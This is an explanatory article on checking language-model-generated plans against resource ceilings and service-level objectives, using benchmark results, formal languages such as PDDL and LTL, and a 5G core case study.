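# Checking Language-Model Plans Against Resource Ceilings and Service-Level Agreements

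## Plans, hard limits and external checks

Engineers and researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to propose plans, or sequences of actions, for cloud clusters (groups of computers that run as one), mobile networks, power grids and spacecraft. These systems have limits that apply regardless of what the model writes. A computer has a fixed number of processor cores, a power line has a maximum rated load, and a company may owe its customers money if its service responds too slowly. A separate program can check a plan against these limits by working out what the plan would do, then accepting or rejecting it. This practice predates language models and comes from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that goes back to the STRIPS planning system of 1971.

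### Plans, states and ceilings

Planning researchers describe a system by its *state*, a list of facts that are each true or false at a given moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) defines a *plan* as a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that starts in a state $s_0$ and passes through states $s_1, \dots, s_k$, where the preconditions of each $a_i$ hold in $s_{i-1}$. The plan solves the problem if $s_k$ is the goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, applies almost the same definition to language models, where the actions are calls to the tools that the model may use. The component that proposes the plan is the *planner*.

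True-or-false facts leave out quantities. A *resource ceiling* is a limit on the use of a resource, such as cores, memory, bandwidth, power or money, that applies at every moment of the plan. If $u(s)$ is the use in state $s$ and $C$ is the ceiling, then a plan is *feasible* when every action's preconditions hold and $u(s_i) \le C$ for every $i$. Violations in intermediate states are often easy to miss, because a plan can begin and end well below the ceiling and still exceed it in between.

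A ceiling is a *hard constraint*, a rule that a plan must satisfy to be acceptable. A *soft constraint* is a preference, and ignoring it only makes a plan worse. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a work schedule, where the rule that nobody works two shifts at once is a hard constraint and the preference for two days off in a row is a soft one. The paper also points out that a rule in a language model's prompt behaves like a soft constraint, however strict its wording, because it influences the output but nothing enforces it.

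### Promises about service

Companies that run online services have a second kind of limit. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in its book on running large services, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the time a request takes. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that quantity. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to the target, typically a rebate or a penalty. If missing the target has no explicit consequence, it is an SLO rather than an SLA.

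Unlike a resource ceiling, an SLO sets a target for a share of requests over a period of time, for instance that 99% of calls, averaged over a minute, finish within 100 milliseconds. The period matters because averaging can hide bursts. In Google's example, a system that serves 200 requests in every even second and none in the odd ones has an average load of 100 requests a second, but twice that in the busy seconds. The share matters because average latency can look healthy while one request in twenty takes twenty times as long as a typical one. Because an SLO covers only a share of requests, it tolerates some slow ones by design, and Google advises against promising 100%. A core ceiling has no such allowance, because a sixteen-core machine can never supply seventeen cores.

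### An update on a small cluster

In this example, a cluster has 16 processor cores, treated as a single pool. It runs service A as four identical copies and service B as three. Each copy uses 2 cores, so 14 cores are in use. Service A receives 240 requests a second, and each of its copies can handle 100. Requests wait in a queue when every copy is busy, and the operator's SLO is that 99% of requests wait there at most 50 milliseconds.

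Service A now needs a new version of its software. The operator asks a language model for a plan, several times over, and gets three different answers:

- (a) start four new copies, then stop the four old ones;
- (b) stop one old copy, start one new copy, and repeat until all four are new;
- (c) start one new copy, stop one old copy, and repeat until all four are new.

All three reach the same final state, with four new copies of A and three copies of B on 14 cores. They differ in the maximum number of cores in use and the minimum number of copies of A answering requests at any moment.

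Operators routinely face this choice. *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, from the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters, describes two settings that govern it. One caps how many extra copies may exist during an update, and the other caps how many may be missing. Plan (a) allows four extra and none missing, plan (b) allows none extra and one missing, and plan (c) allows one extra and none missing. Each setting defaults to 25%, which for four copies means one extra and one missing. Neither setting refers to the 16 cores or the 50 milliseconds, so choosing the settings does not establish whether the update is feasible.

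### What makes a check external

Language models often comment on their own plans. Plan (a), for example, might include a comment that the update stays within 16 cores throughout. An external *checker* is a program outside the planner with its own model of the system, meaning a description of the machines, the actions and their effects. It ignores such comments and computes the consequences of the plan's actions itself. A well-known example is VAL, a plan validator from 2004. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL to train a language model, rewarding a candidate plan when VAL confirms that it respects the domain's constraints and reaches the goal.

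A checker can be external even if a language model helped to build it, provided that people settle the domain description before the plan arrives and the planner cannot change it to suit the plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest having a language model draft the description and human experts correct it before any checker relies on it.

Asking a language model to check its own plan is simpler than using an external checker, but it can make the results worse. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 was no better at judging solutions than at finding them in graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two linked points may share a colour. When it criticised its own answers and tried again, the results were worse than its first attempts, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites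 a similar 2025 finding for planning, in which self-critique could lower performance and the gains came from a sound external checker.

Models newer than GPT-4 may well judge plans better. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) gives a reason for optimism: planning tasks have explicit rules, so a model can test each action's preconditions and then write down the next state. A short program could carry out the same steps, and a language model that works through them in prose can make a mistake at any step without any sign of it in the text. This may be good enough for a soft preference, but a model that is usually right cannot guarantee that a plan stays within a hard ceiling.

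### Soundness, completeness and the checker's own model

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an infeasible plan, and *complete* if it never rejects a feasible one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, by rejecting every plan for soundness or accepting every plan for completeness. When the limits are hard, designers usually give up some completeness to keep soundness, because a needless rejection wastes time but a wrong acceptance can make the system fail. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that is sound and complete and also scales to large problems while letting the agent finish its tasks.

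Both properties hold only relative to the checker's model of the system. The capacity check in Kubernetes is an example. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, each container (a packaged program) can declare how much processor time and memory it requests. The scheduler, which picks a machine for each new container, adds the new request to those already on a machine and rejects the placement if the total would exceed capacity, even when the machine is nearly idle. A container may also use more memory than it requested, and the scheduler does not count the excess. The manual warns that such use can exhaust a machine's memory. The scheduler would be right in both cases if every container used exactly what it requested. Real containers do not, and the check cannot detect the difference because it does not measure actual use.

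*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its design. The system checks the plans of language-model agents that carry out tasks such as cancelling an airline booking. Each tool has a contract that states what must hold before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. The system proves that a plan obeys the rules, assuming the tools keep their contracts. During execution, it checks every result against the tool's contract and aborts the run if one breaks it, because the proof no longer applies.

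A sound checker also does not guarantee that the planner will find a good plan. Kambhampati and colleagues note that a planner paired with a checker gets its soundness from the checker, but its completeness depends on the planner's ability to generate the right candidates. In one of their tests, a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names, the pair solved only about 10% of the problems, though every plan it returned was correct under VAL's model.

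### Why checking is easier than planning

Suppose four jobs need 4, 5, 6 and 5 cores, and two machines have ten cores each. Placing the jobs in that order, each on the first machine with room, puts the first two on one machine and the third on the other, and then neither has room for the last job. Pairing 4 with 6 and 5 with 5 fits all four. Checking that packing takes two additions, but finding a valid packing is the bin-packing problem, which is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking a packing of a thousand jobs takes about a thousand additions, while the number of possible packings grows exponentially with the number of jobs.

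The gap between checking and finding is wider still for plans. To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, computes the next state, compares it with the ceilings and moves on to the next action. The work is proportional to the length of the plan. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. It stays that hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states, and a shortest plan may have to pass through exponentially many of them. Bylander's procedure for the general case tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether one plan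 leads from the start to that state and another from there to the goal. It checks each half by splitting it in the same way. The procedure stores only a few states at a time, but it may have to go through all $2^n$ states again at every level of splitting.

These are worst cases, and good heuristics can solve many real packing and planning problems. If a plan is exponentially long, so is its simulation, though this hardly matters for a plan that a language model has written out in full. Plans with branches ("if the refund fails, do this instead") need more than one simulation, because the check has to cover every path. He and colleagues pass their branching plans to Dafny, an automated program verifier. Checking a plan is easier than generating one only for programs that actually carry out the check. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that much of the optimism about self-critique rests on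 verification being easier than generation, and they doubt that this helps a language model. If the model answers by approximate recall, the task's theoretical difficulty makes little difference.

SLAs are the real exception. Simulating plan (b) shows how many copies of service A are running after each step, but not how long requests will wait, which depends on when future requests arrive. The checker must therefore predict the wait, using a queueing formula, a detailed simulator or a *surrogate model*, which is a fast approximation of the real system. Its result is only as reliable as the traffic forecast. Forecast errors can have serious consequences because services commonly have what Google calls a performance cliff, a load beyond which response times deteriorate sharply. One of Google's remedies is to set a stricter internal target than the one it advertises.

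Processor cores would raise the same difficulty if the check had to predict actual use. Kubernetes avoids this by having each container declare an amount in advance, and the operating system can enforce a declared limit on processor time by making the container wait. The check can then add up the declared amounts instead of predicting use. Operators can't do the same for customer requests, because they can't make customers declare them in advance.

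### From proposal to monitoring

The planner writes a plan, usually as text or code, and a translation step converts it into the form that the checker reads. The checker simulates the plan, compares each state with the ceilings and, where there is an SLO, also predicts performance. If it rejects the plan, it can return a bare refusal, a single fault or a full list of faults, and the planner tries again. The number of attempts must be limited. The system built by He and colleagues allows a fixed number, then goes ahead with the strongest partly verified plan and relies on later checks to block any forbidden step. A more cautious design leaves the managed system as it is or switches to a *fallback*, a simple plan or controller that the operator trusts in advance. Once execution starts, a monitor can test each action just before it runs, block it if it would break a rule, and compare the outcome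 with the checker's prediction. Measurement continues after that, since only live traffic shows whether the service is meeting its SLO. In an update like that of service A, Kubernetes by default flags the rollout as stalled after 600 seconds without progress, and the operator can then return to the previous version.

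## Why language models write plans that break limits

At each step of a plan, a planner has to choose an action that brings the goal closer and work out what the system looks like after that action. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) calls these tasks action selection and state prediction. A conventional planning program keeps the state in memory and updates it by fixed rules. A language model works from the text so far, so it has to write down the running state correctly or reconstruct it from earlier steps when needed. Many infeasible plans come from errors in state prediction. Others come from limits missing from the prompt or from requests that no plan could meet.

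### Losing track of a total

Suppose a server has 16 free cores. A plan starts four jobs that need 3, 5, 2 and 4 cores, stops the 5-core job, and then starts two more that need 6 and 2. The running total goes 3, 8, 10, 14, 9, 15, 17, so the last step exceeds the ceiling by one core. Each job fits under the ceiling on its own, and undercounting by one core at any step is enough to hide the violation.

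*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small load-balancing domain built around this kind of count. A plan assigns buckets of traffic to servers. A server can take another bucket only if its load plus one does not exceed its capacity, and it can power off only when its load is zero. In the first task, two servers, each with a capacity of 3, carry one bucket each, and a third bucket is waiting. The goal is to have all three buckets on server 1 and to have server 2 switched off. The shortest plan has four actions: take bucket 2 off server 2, assign it to server 1, assign bucket 3 to server 1, and power off server 2. The plan validator VAL replays these actions, updating the load from 1 to 0 on server 2 and from 1 to 2 to 3 on server 1, and accepts the plan. If the power-off comes first, VAL rejects the plan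 because server 2's load is still 1.

GPT-4o solved that task. The study has 50 tasks in five domains, 40 of them solvable. The models received only prose descriptions, and VAL checked their plans against a hidden formal model. Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that were executable but missed the goal were much rarer. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did best, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks. The success rates are out of date, because although the study appeared in October 2026, its four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite) are from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning. The study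 is more useful for its breakdown of errors, which most benchmarks don't provide.

Counting turns into algebra when an action includes a quantity that can take any value, such as an amount of power or bandwidth. Li and Kingsford study this case with LiquidWorld, a set of 189 problems about mixing liquids. The only action is to pour $v$ litres from vessel $i$ into vessel $j$, after which the concentration of each liquid in $j$ is

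$$c_j' = \frac{\text{vol}_j\, c_j + v\, c_i}{\text{vol}_j + v}.$$

If the sources are pure, a target of 5 litres in proportions of 40%, 40% and 20% just needs pours of 2, 2 and 1 litres. If the sources are mixtures, each pour changes several concentrations at once, so the planner has to solve for all the amounts together. Renting cloud machines that bundle cores and memory in fixed ratios is similar because every machine rented for its memory also adds cores.

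A small program replays the pours and accepts a plan if every liquid ends up within 0.05 litres of its target. Li and Kingsford found failed plans in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B emptied a vessel and later used it as if it were still full. They also found plans in which each calculation was correct but the plan still failed. One reached the right volume of 4 litres, but the second liquid made up 40% of the mixture instead of 26.67%.

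### Peaks between two safe states

Plan (a) for updating service A starts and ends at 14 cores, but it starts all four new copies before stopping any old one, so use climbs to 22 in between, above the cluster's ceiling of 16. Plan (c) has the same eight actions but alternates starts and stops, so it never exceeds 16. A planner that compares only the initial and final states with the ceiling cannot distinguish the two plans.

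For schedules, in which actions have durations and can overlap, Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, state the ceiling as

$$\sum_{i:\ s_i \le t < s_i + p_i} q_{i,r} \le c_r(t) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ and every time } t.$$

Here $s_i$ is the start time of task $i$, $p_i$ its duration, $q_{i,r}$ the amount of resource $r$ it uses, and $c_r(t)$ the capacity at time $t$. The sum covers only the tasks running at time $t$. Capacity can change over time, for example when maintenance takes a machine out of service, so a schedule that fits at 3 a.m. may not fit at 4 a.m.

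### Rules on combinations of choices

Suppose the operator wants to update service B on the same night as service A. The two services share a database, so they must never be mid-update at the same time. A plan that stops one old copy of A and then one old copy of B stays well under the core ceiling, and each action is fine by itself, but together they leave both services mid-update, which breaks the rule.

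Rules of this kind multiply quickly, because $n$ tasks form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. One sample prompt from Jain and Wetter has twelve tasks and forbids more than 40 of the 66 pairs from overlapping. Forbidden overlaps accounted for 48.4% of the errors in Grok 4's invalid schedules and 45.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but only 7.0% in GPT-5's.

### Numbers missing from the prompt

Plan (c) peaks at exactly 16 cores. If another team starts a two-core job after the operator has written the prompt, the same plan peaks at 18. Better reasoning can't correct this, because the model's input doesn't include the current load. The model needs a way to look up that load and has to use it.

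Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested this in a second setting, where the same four models acted step by step through tools. Some tools returned information about the current state, and any action with an unmet precondition ended the run. The instructions advised querying the state when unsure, but only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh query, and in 58% of runs with at least one action, the model never queried the state. The best result was 40%, again from GPT-4o, compared with 77.5% when it wrote the whole plan in advance. The researchers prove that acting step by step need not be harder, because an agent can fetch the task description, write a complete plan and then execute it. Every successful plan from the first setting fitted within the permitted number of tool calls.

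Only the agent's own actions change the state in that benchmark, so a model that tracked them perfectly could manage without queries. On a shared cluster, other users also change the state, so even that model would need queries, and one that rarely makes them would do worse than these figures suggest.

### Many constraints at once

A planner may handle each kind of rule correctly and still fail when several apply together. Jain and Wetter print a sample problem from the easiest of their 200 difficulty levels, in which two server racks have to move to another building. The only convoy is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and from 169 to 203. Rack 1's trip takes 33 minutes and rack 2's takes 58. Neither rack can be ready before minute 41, and the 81 minutes between the outages are too short for both trips, so one rack has to wait until minute 203. If rack 2 waits, it arrives at minute 261 and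 its 41-minute installation ends at 302, two minutes after its deadline. If rack 1 waits, everything fits. A schedule that sends rack 1 first, at minute 88, can therefore no longer meet rack 2's deadline, but the violation only appears more than three hours later.

The benchmark arranges tasks in up to five layers. A problem at difficulty level $k$ has exactly $k$ ordering rules, each requiring a task in an earlier layer to finish before one in a later layer starts, and no rule is implied by the others. In a harder set, Jain and Wetter add resource outages, earliest starts and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap, each with a probability of 75%. A third set presents the same constraints as a data-centre migration. Each level has ten problems, and a solver confirms in advance that every problem has a valid schedule. The models got one prompt, one attempt and no tools.

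The main score is a weighted average of $F(k)$, the share of feasible schedules at level $k$. It equals $\sum_k w_k F(k)$ with $w_k = 2k/(K(K+1))$ and $K = 200$, so level 200 counts 200 times as much as level 1. A perfect model scores 1. The results are from August 2025. The first column covers only five-layer problems, because the harder synthetic set uses the same structure.

| Model | Ordering rules only | All constraint types, synthetic | Data-centre migration |
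|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 (pro version) | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o4-mini | 0.608 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.064 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that the interaction of constraints is the bottleneck and that the depth of the task graph matters much less. The results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this conclusion well. With only ordering rules, both stayed above 70% feasible schedules almost to the top level, but with all constraint types they fell below 70% at levels 40 and 50. The results for the two best models, GPT-5 and o3, don't fit it. Adding the other constraints barely lowered GPT-5's share of feasible schedules and slightly raised o3's,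 and neither model fell below 70% at any level of the synthetic set.

GPT-5 and o3 did fail on the migration problems, at levels 95 and 49 respectively. Jain and Wetter attribute this to the way real equipment ties constraints together, as when a single forklift is due for inspection just before a deadline. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the migration prompts also differ from the synthetic ones in wording, durations and named resources. Grok 4, by contrast, did much better on the migration problems than on the abstract ones. A model's score on synthetic problems therefore seems to be a poor guide to its score on realistic ones, which may be higher or lower.

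No single type of constraint caused most of the errors across all nine models. Ordering errors dominated for o3 (93.7% of its errors) and GPT-5 (68.4%), while exceeded capacities and work scheduled during outages stayed below 12% of errors for every model. These are shares of errors rather than error rates, so they don't show that models rarely break resource ceilings. Each level adds an ordering rule but keeps the number of resources roughly the same, so there are far more ordering rules to break.

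In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) study constraints on the whole course of a plan, such as that a certain door stays locked in every state, or that a box reaches one room at some point after the agent has visited another. A requirement that at least four copies of service A run in every state would have the same form as the door constraint. Their generator takes a solvable problem, computes a shortest plan, and adds constraints that this plan would break while keeping the problem solvable. In one example, three such constraints lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14.

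On block-stacking problems, o3 found a shortest plan in 76% of cases with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. An operator usually needs only a valid plan, so these figures overstate the difficulty of finding a usable one. But with ten constraints, most of the models failed to find any valid plan for most problems. The generator selects constraints that make the shortest plan longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more constraints from the effect of more steps. The printed failures suggest both effects. One plan from o3 has the agent pick up a box it isn't facing, which is an error of state prediction, and one from DeepSeek R1 ignores a constraint.

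### Problems with no feasible plan

Suppose only 15 of the cluster's 16 cores are available and service A must always have at least four copies running. Starting a new copy before stopping an old one would require 16 cores, and stopping an old copy first would leave only three running. No plan can meet both limits, and the useful answer is that none exists, so that the operator can relax one of them.

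Language models rarely recognised when a task was impossible in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. Ten of the 50 tasks were unsolvable, usually because of a small change to a solvable one, such as cutting a server's capacity below the load it had to take over. The models identified these tasks as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. More than half of the correct answers from written plans were for one task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. In the load-balancing domain, only one of 48 written answers identified an impossible task. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

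These are the same older models as before, and reasoning models may well do better. The researchers cite a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems. *R-ConstraintBench*, *LEXICON* and LiquidWorld offer no newer figures because their designers made sure that every problem has a solution. The lack of newer figures matters to anyone who runs a system near capacity, where impossible requests are most likely.

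### Whether better models will make checks unnecessary

There is more reason to expect this than the older literature suggests. On Jain and Wetter's synthetic problems with all constraint types, GPT-4o scored 0.006 and GPT-5 scored 0.924. The more recent LiquidWorld, from October 2026, compares old and new models on identical problems. Besides chain-of-thought prompting, Li and Kingsford tried a structured prompt called MEDAKA, which tells the model to work out every missing amount before it decides on a pour and to write out the state of every vessel afterwards.

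| Model | Chain-of-thought | MEDAKA | MEDAKA, at least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 78.5% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 36.9% | 49.7% |

Part of the gain comes directly from better state prediction. When Li and Kingsford removed the instructions on state tracking and arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 4 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 6.

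The remaining failures are concentrated in the harder problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.1% of the problems that reduce to a system of linear equations, but only 33.3% of those where liquids pass through intermediate vessels and the model has to choose the mixture in them. GPT-5.4 solved 46.5% of these harder problems with the same prompt. MEDAKA raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on them to 87.4%.

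Recent models also break some constraints in other tests. *AdaPlanBench* (June 2026), a benchmark in which models revise plans as they learn of new constraints, reports that GPT-5's final plan satisfied all constraints in 89.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 91.2%. GPT-5 also broke constraints again after the benchmark had disclosed them, about 0.4 times per case on average, so missing information doesn't explain all of its errors. On airline-booking tasks, He and colleagues counted 13 rule violations from GPT-5.4-mini and 27 from a Gemini model when nothing checked the plans, and none with their full system.

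An operator cares about failures per year, which depend on the number of plans as well as the failure rate. If each plan breaks a limit with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ plans is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with MEDAKA failed on 2.7% of the linear problems. Those failures were wrong mixtures rather than exceeded ceilings, but if a system that runs 200 plans a day broke limits at the same rate, it would produce five or six bad plans a day. A model a hundred times more reliable would still produce about twenty a year. To keep the chance of any violation in a year below 10%, the rate would have to fall to roughly 1.4 in a million.

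A benchmark of this size is too small to establish such a rate. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. The linear part of LiquidWorld has 136 problems with three attempts each, so a flawless score would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.7%. Showing that it is below 1.4 in a million would take about two million flawless plans, on problems representative of those the system will face. Real failures also aren't independent, because a model that mishandles one unusual request will probably mishandle similar ones, which may all arrive in the same week.

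These failure rates may overstate how often models fail in practice. The scheduling benchmark gave models no tools, Li and Kingsford switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026. Routine requests in a real deployment may also be easier than benchmark problems, which are designed to be hard. With tools, a model could write a short program that simulates its plan and computes the peak. This would probably remove many of the counting errors, but the improvement would come from adding a check.

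With three attempts, GPT-5.4 found a correct plan for 89.4% of the LiquidWorld problems instead of 78.5% (last column of the table), but Li and Kingsford knew which attempt was correct only because their validator had replayed all three.

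## Putting the plan and its limits into a checkable form

A checker needs a list of actions from a fixed set, a starting state, and limits written as inequalities. Some program, often another language model, has to convert a plan like "bring up a new copy of A, retire an old one, and keep going until they're all done" into that form. The checker's verdict applies only to the converted version, so a mistake in the conversion can make the verdict wrong for the original plan even when the checker works correctly.

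### From a sentence to actions and inequalities

The sentence above describes plan (c) from the cluster example. Converting it takes five steps:

1. The converter replaces each phrase with an action whose arguments have declared types, such as `start(service, version)` or `stop(service, version)`. "Keep going until they're all done" becomes three more start-stop pairs.
2. It matches each name to one real object in the cluster's inventory. If a test service and a production service both go by "A", the converter should ask the operator, because a wrong guess leads to a flawless check of the wrong service.
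3. It converts every quantity to one unit per resource. Kubernetes writes half a core as 500m, where m means thousandths, but the same suffix on a memory request means thousandths of a byte.
4. It attaches the current state, as the cluster itself reports it: four old copies of A, three copies of B and 14 cores in use.
5. It writes the limits as inequalities. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of copies of A and B after action $i$, the core ceiling is $2(a_i + b_i) \le 16$ for every $i$. The rule that A and B never update at the same time is $m_{A,i} + m_{B,i} \le 1$, where $m$ is 1 while a service is mid-update and 0 otherwise.

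The 50-millisecond SLO doesn't fit the last step, because waiting times also depend on future traffic.

Many plans fail before any of this arithmetic starts, because their text doesn't follow the agreed format. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) describes a format check for industrial maintenance plans. Each plan has four numbered lists: the tasks, the software agent that does each task, the other tasks each task depends on, and each task's expected output. The check requires lists of equal length, numbering without gaps, dependencies only on earlier tasks, and agents from an approved list.

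Ozaki and Patel applied the check to 141 plans from each of five models. It passed 97.9% of Mistral Medium's plans and 2.1% of gpt-oss-120b's. When the models received the errors and could try again, gpt-oss-120b's pass rate rose to only 17.0%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 69.5% to 100%. These differences probably reflect formatting more than planning ability. The check also doesn't cover cores or bandwidth, so a plan that passes can still exceed every ceiling.

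### What three formal languages can express

A *JSON schema* specifies the fields a structured text may have, their types and their permitted values. *Constrained decoding* enforces the schema while the model is writing by blocking any next piece of text that would break it. A flat schema gives each field its own list of values, so it can restrict the service field to A or B, but it can't make one field's permitted values depend on another field. A *discriminated union* can, because the value of one field selects which of several branches governs the rest. Neither kind of schema can keep a running total or look up the current state.

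PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes actions by their preconditions and effects. Version 2.1 adds numeric quantities and durations. Starting a copy might look like this:

```
(:durative-action start-copy
  :parameters (?c - copy)
  :duration (= ?duration 30)
  :condition (and (at start (stopped ?c))
                  (at start (<= (+ (used-cores) 2) (capacity))))
  :effect (and (at start (not (stopped ?c)))
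               (at start (increase (used-cores) 2))
               (at end (ready ?c))))
```

The copy takes its two cores immediately but becomes ready only after 30 seconds. If a plan stops an old copy ten seconds into the start, service A has three ready copies for the next 20 seconds, which a description without durations would not show. The core ceiling appears in the action's precondition. Every other action that adds cores needs the same line, and if the author leaves it out of one, plans can exceed the ceiling by using that action.

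In temporal logic, a single formula can express a rule for the whole course of a plan. In linear temporal logic (LTL), $G\,p$ means that $p$ holds in every state, $F\,p$ means that $p$ holds at some point, and $p\;U\;q$ means that $q$ eventually holds and $p$ holds until then. The formula $G\,\neg(m_A \wedge m_B)$ forbids simultaneous updates of A and B, whichever actions the plan uses. A *model checker* explores every possible run of the plan and reports any rule that a run breaks. Plain LTL uses only true-or-false facts, so checking a core ceiling requires a plan description that also counts cores, and expressing a time limit in seconds requires an extension such as metric temporal logic.

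| Rule | JSON schema | PDDL 2.1 | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is A or B | yes | yes | yes |
| Only service A may use version 2 | with one branch per service | yes | yes |
| Use never exceeds 16 cores | no | yes, in each action that adds cores | if the plan description counts cores |
| A new copy takes 30 seconds to become ready | no | yes | no |
| A and B never update together | no | yes, through preconditions | yes, in one formula |

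### A planner for a 5G core

Pandey and Küpper (2026), in *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner*, measured what a schema and a checker contribute when a language model plans for a live system. Their system is a test version of a 5G core, the part of a mobile network that registers phones and sets up their data sessions. The core's functions run as whole services, so a surge of new sessions strains one piece of code while the rest sits idle. Moving only the busy procedures into small separate programs, called *handlers*, could relieve the strain. The planner decides which procedures to move and when.

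About every 40 seconds, a program reads the core's logs and computes three measures of load. It then applies fixed thresholds to these measures to choose one of four modes, such as normal operation or scaling up. The language model, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the measures and the mode and returns a plan $p = (\iota, \mu, S)$. Here $\iota$ is the *intent*, a label for the situation, $\mu$ is the mode and $S$ is the set of handlers to activate. The plan is feasible if the intent and the mode are on the approved lists and $S \subseteq \phi(\iota)$, where $\phi(\iota)$ is the set of handlers allowed for that intent.

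| Intent | Allowed handlers | Possible sets $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | none | 1 |
| Recovery | none | 1 |
| Registration surge | registration observer | 2 |
| Session-establishment surge | registration observer, create | 4 |
| Session-release surge | registration observer, release | 4 |
| Timeout or error | create, modify, release | 8 |
| Degradation | all four | 16 |
| Scale-up | all four | 16 |

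The last column adds up to 52, and with four modes this gives 208 feasible plans. The deployed schema is flat, so it allows any of the eight intents with any of the four modes and any of the 16 handler sets. That makes 512 plans, 304 of which are infeasible.

To test the models without enforcement, Pandey and Küpper removed the schema, the checker and the fallback but kept the allowed sets in the prompt. They ran GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on each of eleven invented load scenarios. Of the 44 plans, 13 were infeasible, five from one model and eight from the other. All 13 had approved values in every field but included a handler not allowed for the plan's intent, so the flat schema would have caught none of them.

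The 13 violations clustered on the same three borderline scenarios in both models, so they are far from independent, and a different choice of scenarios could have given a very different violation rate. Six deliberately hostile inputs, tested in another 24 calls, caused no violations. Pandey and Küpper suggest that the models responded to extreme inputs with cautious, often empty, handler sets, and overreached when a situation looked plausible but ambiguous.

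Unlike the flat schema, a union schema with one branch per intent rules out this class of error, because each branch lists only the handlers allowed for its intent. In an offline replay of 68 calls with strict constrained decoding, neither schema produced violations, and the two led to identical selections. The replay therefore gives no evidence that the union schema lowers the error rate in practice.

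The live system uses a checker to get the same guarantee. If it can decode the output, it applies a *projection*, which deletes the disallowed handlers:

$$\pi(\iota, \mu, S) = (\iota, \mu, S \cap \phi(\iota)).$$

If a plan for a registration surge names both the registration observer and the create handler, only the observer remains. Feasible plans pass through unchanged. If the model's output is unreadable, names an unknown intent or mode, or never arrives, a fallback activates every handler that the current mode permits, which wastes resources but keeps the system running. The resulting plan is always one of the 208.

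Projection works here because every subset of an allowed handler set is also allowed. Plans with ordered steps usually lack this property. For example, deleting one of the starts from plan (c) would leave service A with one copy too few. Projection also relies on the stated intent, so if the model chooses suitable handlers but the wrong intent, projection deletes the suitable handlers. On the 13 recorded violations, projection produced the handler set the researchers had defined as correct in eight cases and the fallback did so in five, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

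On the live core, under sustained session traffic, all 33 plans from the model were feasible without repair. The fallback ran once, because a call had no access key. In another 20 live observation windows, Pandey and Küpper called the model both with and without enforcement. Without enforcement, one of the 20 plans was infeasible (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%). Ordinary traffic seems to produce fewer violations than the invented scenarios, several of which sit on a threshold or contain conflicting signals. Even so, 33 plans without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

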